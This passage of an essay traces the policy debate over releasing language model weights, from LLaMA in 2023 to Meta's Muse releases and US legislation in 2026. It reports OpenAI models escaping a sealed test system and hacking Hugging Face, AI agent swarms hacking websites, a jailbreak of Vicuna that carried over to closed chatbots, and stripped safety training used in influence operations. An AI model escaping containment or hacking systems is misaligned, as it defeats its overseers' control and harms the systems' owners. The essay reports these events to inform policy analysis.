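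Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, a defence to copyright claims in American law. He stressed that he ruled this way because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while torrenting them. None of this contradicts what Meta said about user data, but it does show that the phrase "publicly available" in the LLaMA paper gave readers little information about the training data.

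### Release policy in 2026

For two years after the letter, Meta generally released the weights of its main language models. Zuckerberg explained why in a 2024 essay quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that open source would give more people the benefits of AI and ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also said on a podcast that year that it might be unsafe to open-source a model if its capabilities changed significantly. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

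Meta changed its approach with the Muse models, which replaced Llama as its main family. It released the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without public weights. In August it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, by early September Meta had released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 through its own services but had not decided whether to release its weights. Constantin also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not models it classes as a systemic risk, so Meta would gain little legal relief by opening its most capable ones.

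Two releases in October 2026 show the resulting policy. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's two most capable models to date. Meta offered them through an API and a coding product, and reserved the stronger model for subscribers. Three days later it published the weights of a less capable model, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described as having 816 billion parameters. That is more than twelve times the size of the largest LLaMA, but the model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token and can run on two expensive desktop computers.

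Meta prepared this release very differently from the one in February 2023. It gave the open version extra safety training because, it said, open weights "carry their own considerations", and it tested the model against its framework's thresholds before release. In the model card, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Meta explained that the extra training was meant for people running the model without any safeguards around it. Lambert thought Meta had probably added this training to Muse Spark 1.2, lowering its score on a general capability index by about one point.

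The licence is also stricter in some ways than Llama 2's. It includes a list of acceptable uses and requires a separate agreement from companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders, which is much the same weakness that LLaMA's research licence had.

Zuckerberg set out the reasoning in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. His main argument is about the balance of power. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, he wrote, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argued that widely available AI would make computer systems safer, because defenders would use it to find and repair weaknesses and would have more computing power than attackers. He also wanted American open models to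 be the best in the world. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open as the best American open model, but behind the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

These are arguments for letting many people use powerful AI, which doesn't always require giving them the weights. Zuckerberg promised everyone free or affordable access, and Meta can provide that from its own servers. This makes the essay easier to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed, but it also means that Meta now keeps the kind of control over its strongest models that the senators recommended in 2023.

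Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported Mark Zuckerberg's promise that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them. In the essay he also proposed that AI companies give the government early versions of new models during training, so that officials could protect critical systems before the public got access.

Zuckerberg is less convincing on biological and chemical weapons. He argued that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so, and that governments could more easily control physical materials than knowledge. If harmful cases began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that with Muse Wonder by changing the model or cutting off users, but with Muse Spark Open it could only change what it released next.

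## Whether open release was the danger the senators saw

All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were worried about open models, but mostly about those that would come after LLaMA, and none argued that LLaMA itself had done serious harm. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Defenders of open release disagreed with both the witnesses and the senators about how valuable a developer's control is, how much harm open weights add, and what the law should do.

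### Control after release

Amodei agreed with the main argument of the senators' letter, that a developer can respond to abuse only while it runs the model itself. He said that after an uncontrolled release the model is "entirely out of your hands", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He thought it might be possible to release a model with safeguards that were harder to remove, but he called that a much harder problem and urged the senators to challenge the advocates of open models to solve it. Nobody has fully solved it, and people who download a model can still undo its safety training.

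Bengio worried that although training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, someone could cheaply adapt a public one, for example to behave like an internet troll. He said at first that he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, which was feasible because so few companies could make them.

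Defenders of open weights reply that outsiders can also study and repair the models they download. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, compares open models to open-source software, which developers around the world have improved for decades and now supports most of the internet and parts of the US military.

There is good evidence that open release helps researchers study AI models. In the same week as the hearing, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a way of defeating the safeguards of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on LLaMA. The same inputs often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers did not have. They warned the companies before publishing. Access to an open model had helped outsiders find a weakness in closed ones, though a less scrupulous group could have done the same.

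The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. When programmers fix a security hole in an open-source program, most users want the new version because the hole puts them at risk. Someone who uses a language model for fraud has the opposite incentive and will keep the old copy. Outsiders can therefore make open models safer for most people, who want safe models, but this does little about the users the senators were worried about.

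Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee control either. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its leading models had got out of a sealed test system and broken into Hugging Face. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI had not released these models to anyone, though it could still shut them down.

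### How much harm open weights add

Controlling a model matters less if it gives criminals nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Christopher Manning, who had told VentureBeat that LLaMA's release was not an unacceptable risk, pointed out that other people were releasing comparable models. By June 2023 the public could download Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government, and Manning considered it better than LLaMA. He concluded that Meta's release had made little difference to how fast language models improved or spread. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI and had no connection to the Falcon model, asked whether the US government was going to tell the Emirates not to publish the model.

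Manning's comparison with Falcon is a better argument about June than about February, because Falcon came out about three months after LLaMA. When LLaMA leaked, it was well ahead of any other model the public could download. The comparison shows that the leak gave people a short head start, and that the United States could not have kept such models scarce for long by restraining Meta alone.

Vipul Ved Prakash, who had said that spammers had cheaper tools, also compared language models to programming languages, arguing that nobody restricts the languages even though people write malicious programs in them. He is probably right about bulk spam, where volume matters more than good writing. His argument is less convincing for fraud aimed at one person, because a fluent, well-informed message may be what the criminal lacks.

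Amodei partly agreed with the defenders. He told the senators that the benefits of small and medium-sized open models might outweigh their drawbacks, and that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He worried much more about where larger open models would lead. He expected that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he thought misinformation was already a problem.

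#### Documented misuse

The best-known early case after the letter was "Allie", a sexual chatbot that an anonymous creator had built on LLaMA. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*, which relies on June 2023 reporting by The Washington Post, describes role-play that allegedly included rape and abuse. The creator told the Post that text role-play with a computer was a safe outlet because no other person was involved. The entry lists only the "general public" as harmed. Allie shows that people used LLaMA for things OpenAI would have tried to block, but it is weak evidence that this harmed anyone.

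Political influence operations are more serious. In 2024 researchers at Clemson University identified 686 automated accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times, mostly in support of Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. The operators first used OpenAI's models and later switched to a version of Llama 3 altered to refuse fewer requests. The security company Recorded Future found that CopyCop, a Russian network that publishes invented news on fake media sites, was using OpenAI's models in 2024 but by September 2025 was running altered versions of Llama 3 on its own machines.

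These cases are useful because the operators had tried both kinds of model. They already had ChatGPT, so they did not need open weights to produce convincing text. Open weights gave them a model whose developer could not inspect their requests or close their accounts, which is the loss of control Amodei had described. It is much less clear whether this let them deceive more people. Neither group of researchers showed that the posts changed how anyone voted. By 2024, the operators could also have chosen an open model from several other companies.

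The best-known military case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount by the field's standards. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its terms, which then prohibited military uses, but it had no way of enforcing those terms against the Chinese army.

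ChatBIT supports the senators' prediction that terms of use would not stop a determined user, but it does not show that Llama made the Chinese army more capable. Reuters found no evidence that anybody had put ChatBIT into service, and Chinese companies were already releasing strong models of their own. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so the Chinese army would have little need for Meta's.

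#### Attempts to measure it

In 2024 a group of 25 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone claiming that open models increase a risk should first describe the threat and establish how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked. They should then show what risk the open model added and how hard it would be to defend against. When the researchers applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that most had skipped some of these steps, so the research could not establish how much risk open models added.

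They found the evidence stronger for fake sexual images of real people. Blumenthal had said at the hearing that a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion expressly to produce such material. The senators used Stable Diffusion in their letter only as a warning about LLaMA, but the case against open release was better supported for image generators than for LLaMA.

In 2024, Meta had 62 employees, half of them experienced in computer security, attempt one hacking challenge using only the internet and a similar one using Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant improvement in how many they completed. That is reassuring about Llama 3, but the sample was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

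OpenAI used a different method in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. Its researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, to estimate what a well-resourced bad actor might achieve with it. The altered model generally did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. It was slightly better at biology than the other open models they tested, but the researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what people could already do. This is close to the assessment the senators had wanted from Meta, though OpenAI was judging its own product, and a test score is only a rough guide to what a person could do in a laboratory.

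Measuring each release against the ones before it can also miss how small increases in risk add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that every new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the last, and that every developer reasonably calls this a small difference. After ten releases, attackers have a tool about 63% more useful than the original, though no single decision looked dangerous. Marginal risk is therefore a poor way to decide how capable open models should be allowed to become, even though it is the right way to judge whether one company's release did harm.

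In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so Amodei's forecast was about right on when companies would start to worry. Later that year the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that is roughly right, a closed developer's safeguards help only for a limited time before someone can download a similar model without them. It is much less certain whether open models have actually made an attack more likely, and no study of LLaMA could settle that.

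### What rule should follow

Some of the letter's critics thought it was itself a form of regulation. Adam Thierer feared informal pressure on the companies that host open models, and William Falcon told VentureBeat that it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was "running scared" of open models and acting through OpenAI. He compared this to Microsoft's past attempts to discredit the free operating system Linux.

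Little of this has come true. Meta still released Llama 2, and Hugging Face kept hosting open models. Three years later, Microsoft published the industry letter defending open weights. Thierer reasonably argued that a senator can influence a company without passing a law, but no one seems to have said that the letter deterred them from releasing a model.

The witnesses wanted formal rules. Bengio asked the government to define which systems were dangerous, to keep updating the definition, and to make sure developers carefully evaluated future models before releasing them. He said he had supported open source throughout his career, and that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. He also wanted universities to review AI research as they review medical experiments, because a rich bad actor could scale up code that a university had published.

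On liability, Russell argued that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company. He admitted that it was unclear where liability for an AI model should lie, and said that investigators would need a way to trace a harmful output back to its model. The uranium comparison assumes that the product is extremely dangerous, just as Prakash's comparison with programming languages assumes that it is not. Russell's other main proposal, removing systems from the market when they break the rules, would work well for a model on a company's servers but badly for one that thousands of people had already copied.

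#### The senators' proposals

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their first AI bill on 14 June 2023, the day before Meta's answers were due. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), concerned Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. It would remove that protection if the claim involved the service's "use or provision" of generative AI.

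The bill did not mention open weights, and it is not obvious how it would have applied to them. It would have removed a defence without creating new grounds for suing, so a fraud victim would still have had to show that some other law made Meta responsible for what a stranger did with LLaMA. A website that hosted models might have faced more risk, since it could arguably be "providing" them. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* argued that the bill could stop a digital revolution before it started. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 13 December 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

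In September 2023 the senators outlined a much broader law. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), archived by AGORA, proposes that an independent body license companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report serious incidents. People harmed by a model could sue.

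The outline did not mention open weights either, but two of its proposals would have affected them. It would have required testing of any model as capable as GPT-4 before release, whether or not the weights were public. It would also have limited the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, and a company probably could not have obeyed that limit while letting anyone in the world download its weights. Congress did not enact the framework.

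The senators finally dealt with open models directly in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

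The bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone access to the model outside the developer's custody, and expressly includes an open-source release. Sending weights to a few approved researchers would also count, so Meta could not have avoided the programme by calling its release restricted. The definition turns the main lesson of the letter into a legal rule.

The bill would require developers to take part in the tests, but it sets no score that a model must reach, so a company could apparently get a worrying report and release the weights anyway. Amodei had wanted models to pass safety tests before release. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, which might include licensing, and Congress would then have to pass them.

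LLaMA would also have been far below the threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token of training text. For the largest LLaMA, that is 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/180 of the threshold. The open model that Meta released in October 2026 uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by the same estimate it would reach the threshold only after training on about 400 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as LLaMA was trained on. A limit based on computation may therefore miss efficient open models that are much more capable than the one that prompted the letter.

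The bill could create a different problem for people who adapt the largest open models. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for commercial use as a developer, so a small company that did so might have to join the programme too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published an analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), that mentions a handful of small issues but strongly supports the bill.

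In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. They wrote that swarms of AI agents had recently hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The speaker of the House had already indicated that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Separate Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

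Hawley's main concern had meanwhile changed. In 2023 he had asked Meta about a model that had left its control, but at a hearing on 30 September 2026 he concentrated on "rogue" agents. OpenAI had just shown that this danger could come from models it still held. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his call for regulation as at odds with much of his party. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The bill is a narrow version of what Russell had suggested three years earlier.

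#### Federal policy on open weights

The executive branch has been friendlier to open models than the two senators. In July 2024, President Biden's Commerce Department concluded that there was no need to restrict open models for the time being, Fortune (2024) reported. The Trump administration went further in its July 2025 AI plan, calling for developers to make open models freely available to anyone in the world, according to The Jerusalem Post.

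In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. Officials discussed the details with AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the guidelines applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempted open models from American companies. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

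That is a sensible goal, but the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. If open models are well behind the best closed ones, they would not meet the test for advanced hacking abilities and do not need an exemption. The exemption matters only once an open model becomes that capable, which is when a review before release would be most valuable, because the developer could not fix a mistake afterwards. The Daily Signal's sources said the administration might add open models later. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders know about the exemption only from press reports.
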